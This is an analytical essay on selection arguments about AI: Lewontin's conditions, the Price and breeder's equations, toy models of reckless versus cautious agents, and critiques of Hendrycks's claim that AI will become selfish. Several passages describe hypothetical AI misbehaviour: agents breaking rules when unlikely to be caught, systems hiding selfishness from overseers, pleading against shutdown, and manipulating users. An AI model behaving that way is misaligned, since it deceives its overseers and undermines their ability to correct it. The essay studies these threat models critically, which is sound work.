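# What selection arguments must assume before they predict anything about AI

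## Natural selection and how it could apply to AI systems

Natural selection is a process in which a population changes because some of its members leave more copies or descendants than others. Charles Darwin proposed it in 1859 to explain how living species change. The logic does not require living things, and people soon began to apply it to machines. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world (Boudry and Friederich, 2025, *The Selfish Machine?*).

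Companies and private users copy some AI systems, adapt others and abandon the rest. If a trait leads people to copy a system more, later systems should show more of that trait, regardless of what anyone intended. A selection argument predicts the traits of future AI systems based on which systems survive and spread. Several writers expect selection to favor selfishness, which here means only that a system increases its own spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

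The slogan "what spreads survives" is nearly empty on its own, since whatever spreads will be common later. Using it to predict what future AI will be like requires knowing which traits spread, whether later systems inherit them, and whether anyone can interfere.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, 2026) that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered that they had overstated how close the danger is. But he accepts that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be a serious threat, as the three note in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026). In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in silicon as much as in carbon. The two sides disagree about whether the conditions that produce such creatures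 hold for AI, or soon will.

### Selection without biology

Suppose people pass round a chain letter in two wordings. Each recipient copies the letter word for word, posts the copies and throws the original away. Wording A leads readers to send three copies on average, while wording B leads them to send two. If the two wordings start in equal numbers, A makes up 60 per cent of the letters after one round of copying, 69 per cent after two rounds and 98 per cent after ten.

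The arithmetic comes from the simplest mathematical model of natural selection, the replicator dynamics. Write *p* for A's share of the letters, and *a* and *b* for the average number of copies that each wording brings. A's share after one more round is then

*p*′ = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith sets out this model in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* and calls it an idealisation. It assumes perfect copying, synchronised rounds, and no new letters from outside, and almost no real population meets these conditions.

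Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist, looked for conditions loose enough to cover the untidy cases too. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three: individuals differ, the differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. A later version, reprinted in 1985, is more abstract and easier to apply:

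- Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
- Heredity: the variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members.
- Differences in fitness: different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either at once or in later generations.

The chain letter meets all three conditions, and selection stops if any one of them fails. If there were only one wording, there would be no variants to select among. If readers composed their own letters instead of copying the one they received, wording A would not become more common by prompting more of them to write. And if each letter led to two copies whichever wording it had, the wordings' shares would change only by chance.

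The two versions differ over what offspring have to inherit. In 1970 Lewontin required fitness to be heritable, which is too strict. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines a generation in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones. If height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has. Similarly, a trait of AI systems, such as a particular wording, might become common during a short burst of popularity and stay common after the reason for it has gone.

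Lewontin left a good deal open on purpose. Genes, imitation or any other source of resemblance will do for heredity. Nor does anyone have to be fighting over something scarce: two strains of bacteria in a broth with more than enough food undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. (Godfrey-Smith uses much the same case to catch out the later wording. Every cell leaves exactly two offspring, so a count of offspring finds no difference at all. Yet a type that divides daily grows by a factor of 2 each day, and a type that divides every second day by only about 1.41. One has to count copies against the clock.)

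The plainest case Lewontin reported was selection among molecules rather than organisms. The biologist Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, and under some conditions a variant copied faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, this variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and ordinary RNA every 4.1, so the ratio of variant to ordinary RNA would increase more than a thousandfold in forty-one minutes of steady growth. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the ratio stayed the same. The molecules and their heredity were the same in both mixtures, so the variant's advantage depended on the chemical.

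Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, but he was uneasy about how readily his colleagues assumed that they do. He wrote that there was plenty of theory about selection among things other than individual organisms, but almost no direct verification. The same caution applies to extending the idea to software.

### What an AI system is made of

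Most of the systems in this debate are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A model's behavior depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly.

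Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's existing weights, usually with far less data, to adapt it to a task or a style of speaking. Developers increasingly seek improvements from this kind of refinement after the main training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of a large international review of the field. A prompt is text that the model receives while somebody is using it. It influences what the model does on that occasion without changing the weights. An agent is a model plus software that gives it a task and tools such as a web browser, keeps notes for it, and calls it repeatedly as the work goes on. Thousands of agents can run on the same weights with different prompts, so two agents may behave quite differently even though they have identical weights.

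The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and sells access, whereas anyone can download, copy and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

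Boudry and Friederich argue that people decided to build and release GPT-5, and that GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself, even though the numbering suggests that one descends from the other. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from the observation that AI systems play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors, but in its model people still decide which designs receive computing power, and so which lineages continue.

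Fine-tuning makes it easy to mistake other kinds of change for selection. If a company retrains every copy of its assistant to be more polite, average politeness rises without any selection. If the company changes nothing and customers switch from a rude assistant to a polite one, average politeness rises by selection. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call the first pattern transformational and the second variational. Their example of transformational change is stars, whose population ages because each star goes through the same life history. In variational change, which Darwin described, the members stay the same and their proportions shift. Levins and Lewontin thought that, as far as anyone knew, only living things evolved this way.

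AI development combines selection with the inheritance of acquired improvements. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares selection among existing models or agents to Darwinian evolution. It compares learned improvements that later models inherit to the evolution described by Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

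The claim that evolution will shape AI may mean that selection occurs among AI systems, that selection is the strongest influence on some trait of those systems, or that selection will push the trait in a particular direction. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Selection requires very little. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, restates Lewontin's conditions as variation, retention and differential fitness, and argues that AI systems will easily meet them, since developers build on earlier systems and some designs spread further than others. Boudry and Friederich, who reject his conclusion, grant that many ordinary markets meet the conditions too. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that modern AI does not naturally have heritable variation because many models are monolithic and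 cannot generate any. This is reasonable as a description of one set of weights, but much less convincing for the many fine-tuned versions, prompts and agents that people make from it.

In practice, too, a system can meet some of the conditions for selection without meeting them all. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes tiny language models that copy themselves from a "genome" of program code written by a leading commercial model. The copies varied and inherited their parents' features, which met two of the conditions, but the experimenters had still not observed selection because their minimal ancestor copied itself too well. To look for selection, they had to deliberately build a poor replicator, one that rarely makes an exact copy, and let it evolve in a population.

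Selection can also occur without explaining much. Suppose, in the chain letter example, that more threatening letters get copied more, but everyone who copies a letter tones the threats down a bit. The letters may then get milder even though selection favours threats in every round. An identity called the Price equation separates the two effects. In AI, the developer who retrains each new version is in the position of the copyist. Godfrey-Smith points out that selection can work on variation that already tends in some direction, even a useful one, but may then explain less than it does when variation is random. Harris gives the extreme case of a line of programs in which each designs exactly one successor. Fitness along such a line can take any course, including a steady fall to zero, because there is never a second candidate to select. So Hendrycks's claim that natural selection "may be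 a dominant force in AI development" goes beyond what Lewontin's conditions can establish.

Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions for selection just as wolves do, but those conditions don't determine which traits are selected. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and got them. Both cases involved variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, and the outcome depended on what the breeders wanted. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks establishes selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that fit only blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Hendrycks connects the two with the premise that competition will weaken human control over which systems survive, but this is a claim about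 companies, armies and governments that needs separate evidence.

We therefore need to examine the step from "selection is taking place" to "selection will make AI systems selfish, deceptive, or power-seeking". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators have no reproducible way to tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. A forecaster has much the same problem, and must settle five factual questions before taking that step.

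A selection argument about an AI trait must assume five things. First, the trait varies enough between systems to affect which ones spread. Second, the trait is heritable, so systems that have it tend to have successors that have it, even after developers retrain them. Third, the trait causes systems to leave more copies than systems without it, under the conditions they actually meet. Fourth, there is enough time, which Hendrycks rightly counts in generations, or rounds of copying, rather than in years. Fifth, there is no central control, because anyone able to decide which systems people copy, and to stop the rest, could breed against the trait. This is why Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

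## The argument that natural selection will make AI selfish

### From Butler to Bostrom

Samuel Butler predicted the supremacy of machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He thought usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He suggested, for instance, that watches might one day drive clocks extinct.

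Butler did not expect the new rulers to be selfish. They would have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice", and would keep us much as we keep horses and dogs. They would treat us kindly because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He accepted that this dependence might end if machines could ever reproduce by themselves. He closed by urging his readers to destroy every machine immediately.

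In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about how competition might change minds. In one of his scenarios, people copy their brains into software, and the resulting "uploads" compete for work. Uploads that buy specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for making decisions outcompete those that insist on doing these things themselves. The process could end in a rich and very capable society with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom did not claim that this would happen, and he saw no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution leads there by default.

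He argued that if it does, only a singleton could prevent it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of the leading powers, or even a moral code that everyone shared and that included its own enforcement.

He thought only a singleton would suffice. If one country taxes the efficient but mindless modules and subsidises conscious minds, it loses some productivity, and countries without such a policy outgrow it. The country has stopped selection among its own inhabitants, but selection among countries now works against it. It may even drop the policy early because it expects to be outgrown. A singleton has no rivals, so it can keep the policy despite the lost productivity.

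This argument assumes that protecting what we value takes a lot of resources and that slower-growing powers eventually lose out. The second assumption is not obvious because, as Bostrom pointed out, being outcompeted can mean either dying out or holding a shrinking share of a growing total. A country could hold a shrinking share indefinitely if its neighbours respected its property. Bostrom doubted that they would, and he thought the shrinking share would be a disaster anyway because so many resources would go to worse uses.

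### Hendrycks's premises

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is concerned with the AI products of competing companies and armies, and he makes a more definite prediction than Bostrom did. One can set out his argument in seven steps:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. Later systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate them.
3. Some systems spread more than others.
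4. So natural selection acts on AI systems.
5. Selection may come to outweigh human design in settling what AI systems are like.
6. In this setting, selection favours selfish traits.
7. So the most influential AI systems will be selfish.

The first four steps apply Lewontin's conditions, which many harmless things meet. Hendrycks lists languages, musical genres, legal systems and car designs. His most detailed example is the web browser. Chrome offered tabs and pop-up blockers while Internet Explorer was gaining a reputation for being slow and insecure, so users switched, and Chrome's rivals began to imitate it. Browsers varied, new versions resembled old ones, and some spread at the expense of others, and browsers improved as a result. Hendrycks explains that many evolving things pose no threat to humanity because they are not agents, cannot exist without people, or do not compete with us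 much. So he accepts that the danger has to come from something beyond the first four steps.

The prediction then depends on steps 5 and 6. In step 5, Hendrycks claims only that selection "may" dominate, which is not enough to show that selfish AI is likely. In the headline claim of his lecture slides, he writes that natural selection "will dominate", which would solve this problem if he could show it. Near the end of his paper, he argues that since selection is assured, the only remaining question is how intense it will be. But what selection will favor is also an open question, since intense selection for reliability would produce very reliable systems.

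Steps 5 and 6 are also hard to defend together. Hendrycks counts it as natural selection when a company picks whichever AI system will keep it competitive, since competition leaves the company little choice. He says that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection in this sense, which makes step 5 easy to grant. But this definition also covers every customer who prefers an honest assistant and every firm that withdraws a product after a scandal, which makes step 6 much harder to establish. If we count only selection that nobody steers, the gap that Boudry and Friederich found returns, and step 5 needs separate evidence.

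A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), complained that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments where a formal model would have been very useful. Evolutionary biology and economics have many models to borrow. The complaint is fair, because a model would have to quantify how much a selfish trait helps a system spread and how much people's efforts against the trait hold it back, and without some idea of both we cannot tell which effect would be stronger.

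### How competition is supposed to loosen control

Hendrycks tells a story, which he labels hypothetical, rather than presenting a model. Companies give AI agents goals and side-constraints, which are rules about what an agent must not do in pursuing its goal, such as "don't lie". At first, people check the agents' work carefully. After months without a correction, the checks look like a waste of money, and the companies drop them. They also give vaguer instructions. An agent that has spent a year producing advertisements from detailed briefs now receives only a request for another campaign. Companies may give agents bank accounts, control over other agents, and the power to hire and fire so that they can carry out such open-ended jobs. Companies that refuse to make these changes have higher costs and lose business to competitors that make them.

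Armies face a harsher version of the same choice. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly be defeated if they hold back and the enemy does not. The commanders may well accept the 10 per cent risk, even if losing control could mean the end of humanity.

All this supports step 5. For step 6, Hendrycks compares an agent whose rule is "never break the law" with one whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can, and occasionally more. He expects it to do better overall, and expects other companies to adopt similar agents.

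Having more options is an advantage only if the agent uses them well and other people do not mind that it has them. A bank might prefer to deal with a company whose agents are unable to cheat. Hendrycks allows for fines, since his looser rule lets an agent risk getting caught only where the fines do not exceed the profits. But the size of the advantage depends on how often courts and customers catch cheats and how heavily they punish them, which he does not try to measure. Delegating work to an agent also does not require letting it cheat, since a company can hand over a whole advertising campaign and still forbid the agent to lie.

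Cheating for one's company is also different from cheating the company. Boudry relies on this distinction in his plain-language summary of Boudry and Friederich's paper, where he argues that even hostile states want powerful weapons but have no use for weapons that turn on their makers. For Hendrycks's prediction to come true, an agent that has learned to deceive regulators must also become willing to deceive its owners. That might happen, but it depends on how training in one situation affects behaviour in another, which we cannot infer from selection among companies.

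Hendrycks adds that the process reinforces itself, because selfish agents will persuade their overseers to delegate more, and less oversight will let more selfish agents survive. Boudry and Friederich find a similar argument about deception close to circular. An AI system that hides its selfishness so that people will not weed it out must already be selfish. For selection to explain that selfishness, it would have to build up gradually over many generations without the designers ever noticing and acting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. Their objection leaves open the possibility that training produces a selfish system by accident, and the feedback Hendrycks describes could then make selfishness more common.

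### Reciprocity, kinship and groups

Evolution has produced altruism as well as selfishness. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that have failed to feed, and worker ants work all their lives for their colony without having young of their own. Hendrycks considers three of the mechanisms biologists use to explain such cases and argues that none would protect people from AI.

Reciprocity means helping those who will help in return, or helping in order to gain a reputation that brings help from others. Hendrycks thinks it will protect people only while they have something to offer. He observes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens, and argues that AI systems far more capable than we are would have as little reason to cooperate with us.

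But a selection argument is about what helps a system spread, and people don't need to be clever to decide which systems to copy and which to switch off. Butler expected kindness from the machines for this reason. Hendrycks considers making AI systems depend on people for their propagation, and compares this to coral, which shelters algae and receives up to 90 per cent of the organic material they produce. He doubts the arrangement would last, because systems that can do without people would be more efficient and selection would favour systems that got round the restriction. He may be right, but his case against reciprocity then needs more than superior intelligence. It also depends on people losing control over copying, which step 5 was supposed to establish.

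AI systems might keep a habit of helping people for a while even after people had lost that control. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity can work through habit or disposition, without any calculation of gains and losses. Evolved dispositions can also lag far behind changes in circumstances. Bostrom points out that men who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all they could to sperm banks, and that most have no such desire. How long the habit would last depends on how quickly generations of AI systems pass, and Hendrycks expects them to pass very quickly.

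Kin selection has a precise condition, known as Hamilton's rule after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is what the help costs the helper, *b* is what the recipient gains, both in offspring, and *r* is their relatedness. For full siblings *r* is one half, so help that costs the helper one offspring must bring the sibling more than two. (Hendrycks writes that kin selection happens only when the ratio of cost to benefit is greater than relatedness, which is the wrong way round. It must be a slip, since on that version kin selection would work best between strangers.)

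An AI system and a person have a relatedness of about zero, so the left side of the inequality is zero however much the person gains. Hendrycks is therefore right that kin selection does not favour AI systems that make sacrifices for us. He also says that AI systems will favour one another because they will be far closer kin to one another than to us. That holds for copies of the same system, where *r* is one and selection favours any help that adds more to the recipient's fitness than it takes from the helper's. It is much less clear for the products of rival companies. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures how much likelier the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same heritable trait, and being made of software does not guarantee that. Hendrycks says in his appendix that an agent may do better to compete with others whose information is unlike its own than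 to collude with them. Kin selection therefore gives us grounds to expect favouritism within lineages of AI systems, and perhaps conflict between lineages, but not general solidarity against humans.

Hendrycks thinks group selection, in which groups of cooperators do better than other groups, would make matters worse. Chimpanzees, for example, are kind to members of their own troop and merciless to other troops. He expects AI systems to treat one another as members of their own group and people as outsiders. He also expects groups made up only of AI systems to outcompete mixed groups unless the people in them add something.

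Yet the groups that compete in his own story are companies and armies, which contain both people and AI systems. Selection among these groups would favour AI systems that serve their own side, including its people, for as long as the people contribute. An AI system loyal to one army would still be a danger to the people it fights. Bostrom likewise saw no reason to think that a struggle over resources would divide neatly by type of agent. He thought that alliances might include different types, and that some of the less efficient agents might bargain their way into the winning alliance. They would be safe afterwards only if the winners could bind themselves permanently to the deal. He suggested that advanced minds might be able to do this, but he could not show that they would.

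If all three mechanisms fail, AI systems will have no evolved tendency to make sacrifices for people. But a system can lack that tendency without tending to harm people, as a calculator does. To conclude that AI systems will tend to harm people, Hendrycks still needs the argument about loose side-constraints, or something like it.

### Two senses of "selfish"

Boudry and Friederich also warn that the word "selfish" can mislead, because a selfish gene is very different from a selfish agent, and they read Hendrycks as worried about selfish agents. Biologists who follow Richard Dawkins call genes selfish as a metaphor. A gene persists by getting copied, so it can be useful to describe it as if it were scheming to spread. But selfish genes can produce unselfish animals. For example, a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder saves the relatives that carry its genes.

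In Boudry and Friederich's example, cocker spaniels have floppy ears and fluffy fur because people find these traits cute. One could also say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders into making more copies of them. Boudry and Friederich think this way of talking is gratuitous, though not strictly wrong, and we can't infer from it whether the dogs are domineering. An AI agent would be selfish in a more ordinary sense if it understood its own situation and had its continued existence among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. People fear this kind of selfishness, and showing that a system's traits help it get copied does not show that the system has it.

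Hendrycks can answer that his definition never required such goals. He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that increases an organism's or a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, unknowingly makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. His examples from AI include a system that pleads with its users not to turn it off, one that imitates a dead relative so that the family cannot bear to lose it, and one that automates a task and leaves people without work. Such systems could spread and do damage without wanting anything, so their lack of selfish goals does not refute him.

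Because his definition includes the word "often", a trait can be selfish without harming anyone. The spaniel's ears then count as selfish, and step 6 is true of almost anything that selection favours and is no cause for alarm. Hendrycks's online textbook, the AI Safety Book, omits the word and defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others. By that standard the fluke is selfish but the spaniel is not, because its breeders get the dog they want. Step 6 then needs evidence that AI systems will spread by harming people, since they might spread by being useful instead. A system that automates a task is an awkward case. Like the power loom, it is selfish in that some people lose their jobs when it spreads, but people copy it because it is useful.

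Hendrycks also doesn't always limit his claims to behaviour. In his introduction he says that selfish AI systems "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", a claim about motives that his definition cannot support. He is more careful in the appendix, where he says that selfishness need not involve seeking power or even self-preservation, because an agent can sometimes spread better by giving up resources to its offspring. He notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where there are no predators. On this account, selection would make AI systems seek power only where power helps them spread.

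## Why the conditions for selection do not say which trait will win

To support his use of Lewontin's three conditions, Hendrycks writes that the Price equation, which contains no reference to genes or biology, formally justifies each of them. The equation does show where each condition matters. But it holds whether selfishness is spreading or dying out in a population, so on its own it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

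### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published the equation in the early 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *z* is how much of a trait one member of the population has, and *z̄* is the average over all members. Δ*z̄* is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
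- *w* is a member's fitness, meaning the number of copies or successors it leaves, and *w̄* is the average fitness.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. To calculate it, take the average of *w* times *z* and subtract *w̄* times *z̄*. It is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- Δ*z* is the average trait value among a member's successors minus the member's own value.
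- E means the average over the population. Multiplying Δ*z* by *w* gives more weight to members with more successors.

The first term is the part of the change due to selection. The second, the transmission change, covers everything else that makes successors differ from their predecessors. Frank insists that this includes lightning strikes and new sources of food.

Subtracting the old average from the new one and rearranging gives the equation. The derivation requires no assumptions about how the population works, so the result is true even of a population whose members do not resemble their ancestors. For the same reason, the equation forecasts nothing until somebody fills in the terms. Filling them in exactly requires knowing who the successors are, which predecessors they came from and what they are like, and this information is available only after the change has happened.

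Some critics call the equation vacuous for this reason, comparing it to the footballer's advice that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this, and that the equation likewise defines selection for people who want to reason about it. This is a good defence of the equation as a definition, but somebody forecasting the traits of future AI already knows what selection is and needs to know which traits it will favour.

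Lewontin's conditions correspond to parts of the equation. The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait. If the members are all alike, the variance is zero, and if the trait is unrelated to how many successors they leave, the slope is zero. In either case, the selection term is zero. Heredity corresponds to the second term, the transmission change, because poor copying can undo what selection has done. So if the conditions hold, the slope is not zero and some resemblance survives copying. They don't determine whether the slope is positive or negative for recklessness, deceit or any other trait, or how large the transmission change is.

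Hendrycks also cites a theorem by the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, which he takes to mean that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. The theorem covers only the part of the change due to natural selection. Frank (2026) explains in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that Fisher wanted to isolate selection as a force, much as a physicist isolates gravity from friction and other constraints on a body's motion. Fisher's book on the subject opens with "Natural Selection is not Evolution." The chain letters could grow milder while selection favoured threats, just as a balloon can rise while gravity pulls it down.

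### Reckless and cautious agents

Suppose half of a population of AI agents is reckless and half is cautious. Let *z* = 1 for reckless agents and *z* = 0 for cautious ones, so that *z̄* is the reckless share. Reckless agents leave 1.2 copies on average, perhaps because they finish jobs sooner and customers order more of them, while cautious agents leave 1.0.

Average fitness is 1.1. The average of *w* times *z* is 0.6, because the cautious half contributes nothing. The covariance is therefore 0.6 − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05, and dividing by 1.1 gives 0.045. If every copy is faithful, the second term is zero and the reckless share rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent. After enough rounds almost every agent will be reckless.

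Now suppose that developers catch 10 per cent of the reckless copies and retrain them to be cautious. The selection term stays the same, since reckless agents still leave 1.2 successors each. But only nine in ten of those successors are reckless, so Δ*z* is −0.1 for a reckless agent and zero for a cautious one. The average of *w*Δ*z* is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and dividing by 1.1 gives −0.055. This loss outweighs the 0.045 gain from selection, so the reckless share falls to 49.1 per cent.

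It does not fall for ever. Write *p* for the reckless share and *m* for the fraction of reckless copies that developers correct. The share after one more round is

*p*′ = 1.2(1 − *m*)*p* / (1 + 0.2*p*)

and it stops changing when *p* = 1 − 6*m*, provided that *m* is below one in six. With *m* at 10 per cent, the share settles at 40 per cent. A population that starts above that level declines towards it, and one that starts with a few reckless agents climbs towards it. The approach is slow: from 50 per cent, the share is still 44 per cent after ten rounds and 42 per cent after twenty. At 40 per cent, selection adds 4.4 percentage points in every round and correction takes the same 4.4 away.

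| Reckless copies that developers correct | Reckless share after one round | Reckless share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 100% |
| 5% | 51.8% | 70% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 40% |
| 15% | 46.4% | 10% |
| 20% | 43.6% | 0% |

Above a correction rate of one in six the trait disappears, because each reckless agent then leaves fewer than one reckless copy on average while each cautious agent leaves one cautious copy. (*Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* gives the name of the general model, with constant fitness differences and directed change between types: the quasi-species model.)

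Hendrycks argues that anyone who thinks natural selection will be negligible must show either that it will not occur or that it will be weak. To show that it will be weak, he argues, they must show that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents and that competition will be mild. The example provides another possible response. With a correction rate of 20 per cent, recklessness vanishes even though reckless agents leave 20 per cent more successors than cautious ones in every round. This assumes that developers can recognise a reckless copy and want to correct it.

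The result also depends on the size of the advantage. If reckless agents left 1.1 copies instead of 1.2, correcting 10 per cent would eliminate them. If they left 1.5, the same correction would leave 70 per cent of the population reckless. A forecaster who knew only that recklessness helps agents spread and that developers correct some of it could not tell which outcome to expect.

The result also depends on whether developers delete or retrain the copies they catch. If they delete them, a reckless agent still leaves more surviving copies than a cautious one, 1.08 against 1.0. The reckless share then rises to 51.9 per cent in the first round and continues towards 100. Retraining works better at this rate because each corrected copy adds to the number of cautious agents.

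Some AI systems are new builds with no predecessor in the population. The original Price equation doesn't cover them, but Frank gives a simplified version of an extension that does. If newcomers make up a fraction *n* of the next generation, the change in the average is 1 − *n* times the change given by the ordinary equation, plus *n* times the difference between the newcomers' average and the old average. If nobody corrects any copies but one agent in ten in each generation is a cautious new build, the reckless share first falls to 49.1 per cent and eventually settles at 40, the same as if developers had corrected one reckless copy in ten.

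Transmission change can also make recklessness more common, because users may strip the safeguards from cautious agents. If they turn 5 per cent of cautious copies reckless while developers keep correcting 10 per cent of reckless ones, the reckless share settles at about 58 per cent. As long as users keep doing this, no rate of correction removes the trait completely.

Biologists can often ignore the second term because, as Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, DNA is copied the same way whatever it encodes, and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness. People, by contrast, usually copy a song or a tool for some purpose of their own and change it to suit. AI developers do much the same when they build on an earlier model to get a better one.

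Nettle simulated three populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five members of the generation before. In the first, singers with simple songs attracted more learners, who copied without bias. In the second, learners picked their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, selection favoured complexity throughout, because singers with complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners' forgetting had a larger effect. Songs became simpler in all three populations, and the graphs look almost identical. The simulations don't measure how strong such biases are in real life, since Nettle chose their strength, but they show that a steady trend is poor evidence of selection. If AI systems became more deceptive year after year, training might be the cause, and selection might even be working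 against deception.

### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders have long used a simpler formula:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S*, the selection differential, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. *R*, the response, is the difference between the offspring's average and the old population average. *h*², the heritability, is the fraction of the variance in the trait that parents can transmit. If hens weigh 2.0 kilograms on average, the breeder chooses parents averaging 2.5 kilograms, and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation should average 2.2 kilograms.

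Unlike the Price equation, the breeder's equation can be used to forecast. A breeder who has estimated a trait's heritability from past generations can choose the parents and predict the trait in their offspring before any hatch. The equation also separates how strongly the environment favours a trait from how well the trait passes on. Selection arguments tend to conflate the two, but each can be studied without knowing the other.

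The breeder's equation gains its predictive power by assuming that there is no systematic correction. In the equation, imperfect heredity can shrink the response to selection but cannot reverse it, because *h*² is never negative. In the agent example, the slope of successors' traits against predecessors' traits is a kind of heritability, and 10 per cent correction still leaves it at 0.9. With a selection differential of 4.5 percentage points, the equation predicts that the reckless share will rise by 4.1 points to 54.1 per cent, but it actually falls to 49.1 per cent. The five-point difference is the average effect of correction on the whole population, since developers turn a tenth of the reckless half cautious. Frank rearranges the Price equation to include both the selection differential reduced by heritability and the average shift in transmission. A selection argument about AI needs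 both parts, and evidence that models resemble their predecessors supplies only the heritability.

The formula also relies heavily on a bell-shaped distribution of the parents' genetic values, which nobody can observe directly, as Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, stress the further assumption that the trait itself causes the differences in fitness, or that the calculation includes every related trait that does. That assumption is reasonable on a farm, where the breeder's decision causes those differences, but much less secure in the wild, where the equation performs poorly.

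### Strong and weak cases of selection

A prediction therefore needs the sign and size of the covariance, the size of the transmission change, and grounds for thinking that both will persist. Persistence is easy to overlook because worked examples assume it. The 40 per cent figure depends on reckless agents leaving 1.2 copies in every future round. If customers began to avoid reckless agents once they were common and notorious, the covariance would change sign. Even if fitness stays constant, the selection term changes with the mix of agents. When only 1 per cent of agents are reckless, the same advantage adds 0.2 percentage points in a round instead of 4.5, because the population varies so little in recklessness.

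Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, offers a way to judge how far such measurements will generalize. He treats selection as a matter of degree, with paradigm cases that fit Darwin's theory closely and marginal cases that meet little more than the minimal conditions. Several properties determine where a population falls, and he regards his list of them as incomplete. The most relevant here are how faithfully members are copied, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how much a member's success depends on its own features.

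Paradigm cases of natural selection need copying that is very accurate but still makes occasional errors. Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate in complex cells of at most about one in ten billion DNA letters per generation, which preserves advantages while still producing new variants. In AI development, the accuracy of copying depends on how the new model is made. Copying a file of weights preserves traits perfectly and creates almost no variation. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because they, too, are copied with almost no variation. Retrained successors vary a good deal, but their developers chose many of the differences, and how much of the earlier model's behaviour survives has to be measured. Models built from scratch resemble older ones mainly because developers reuse designs and data.

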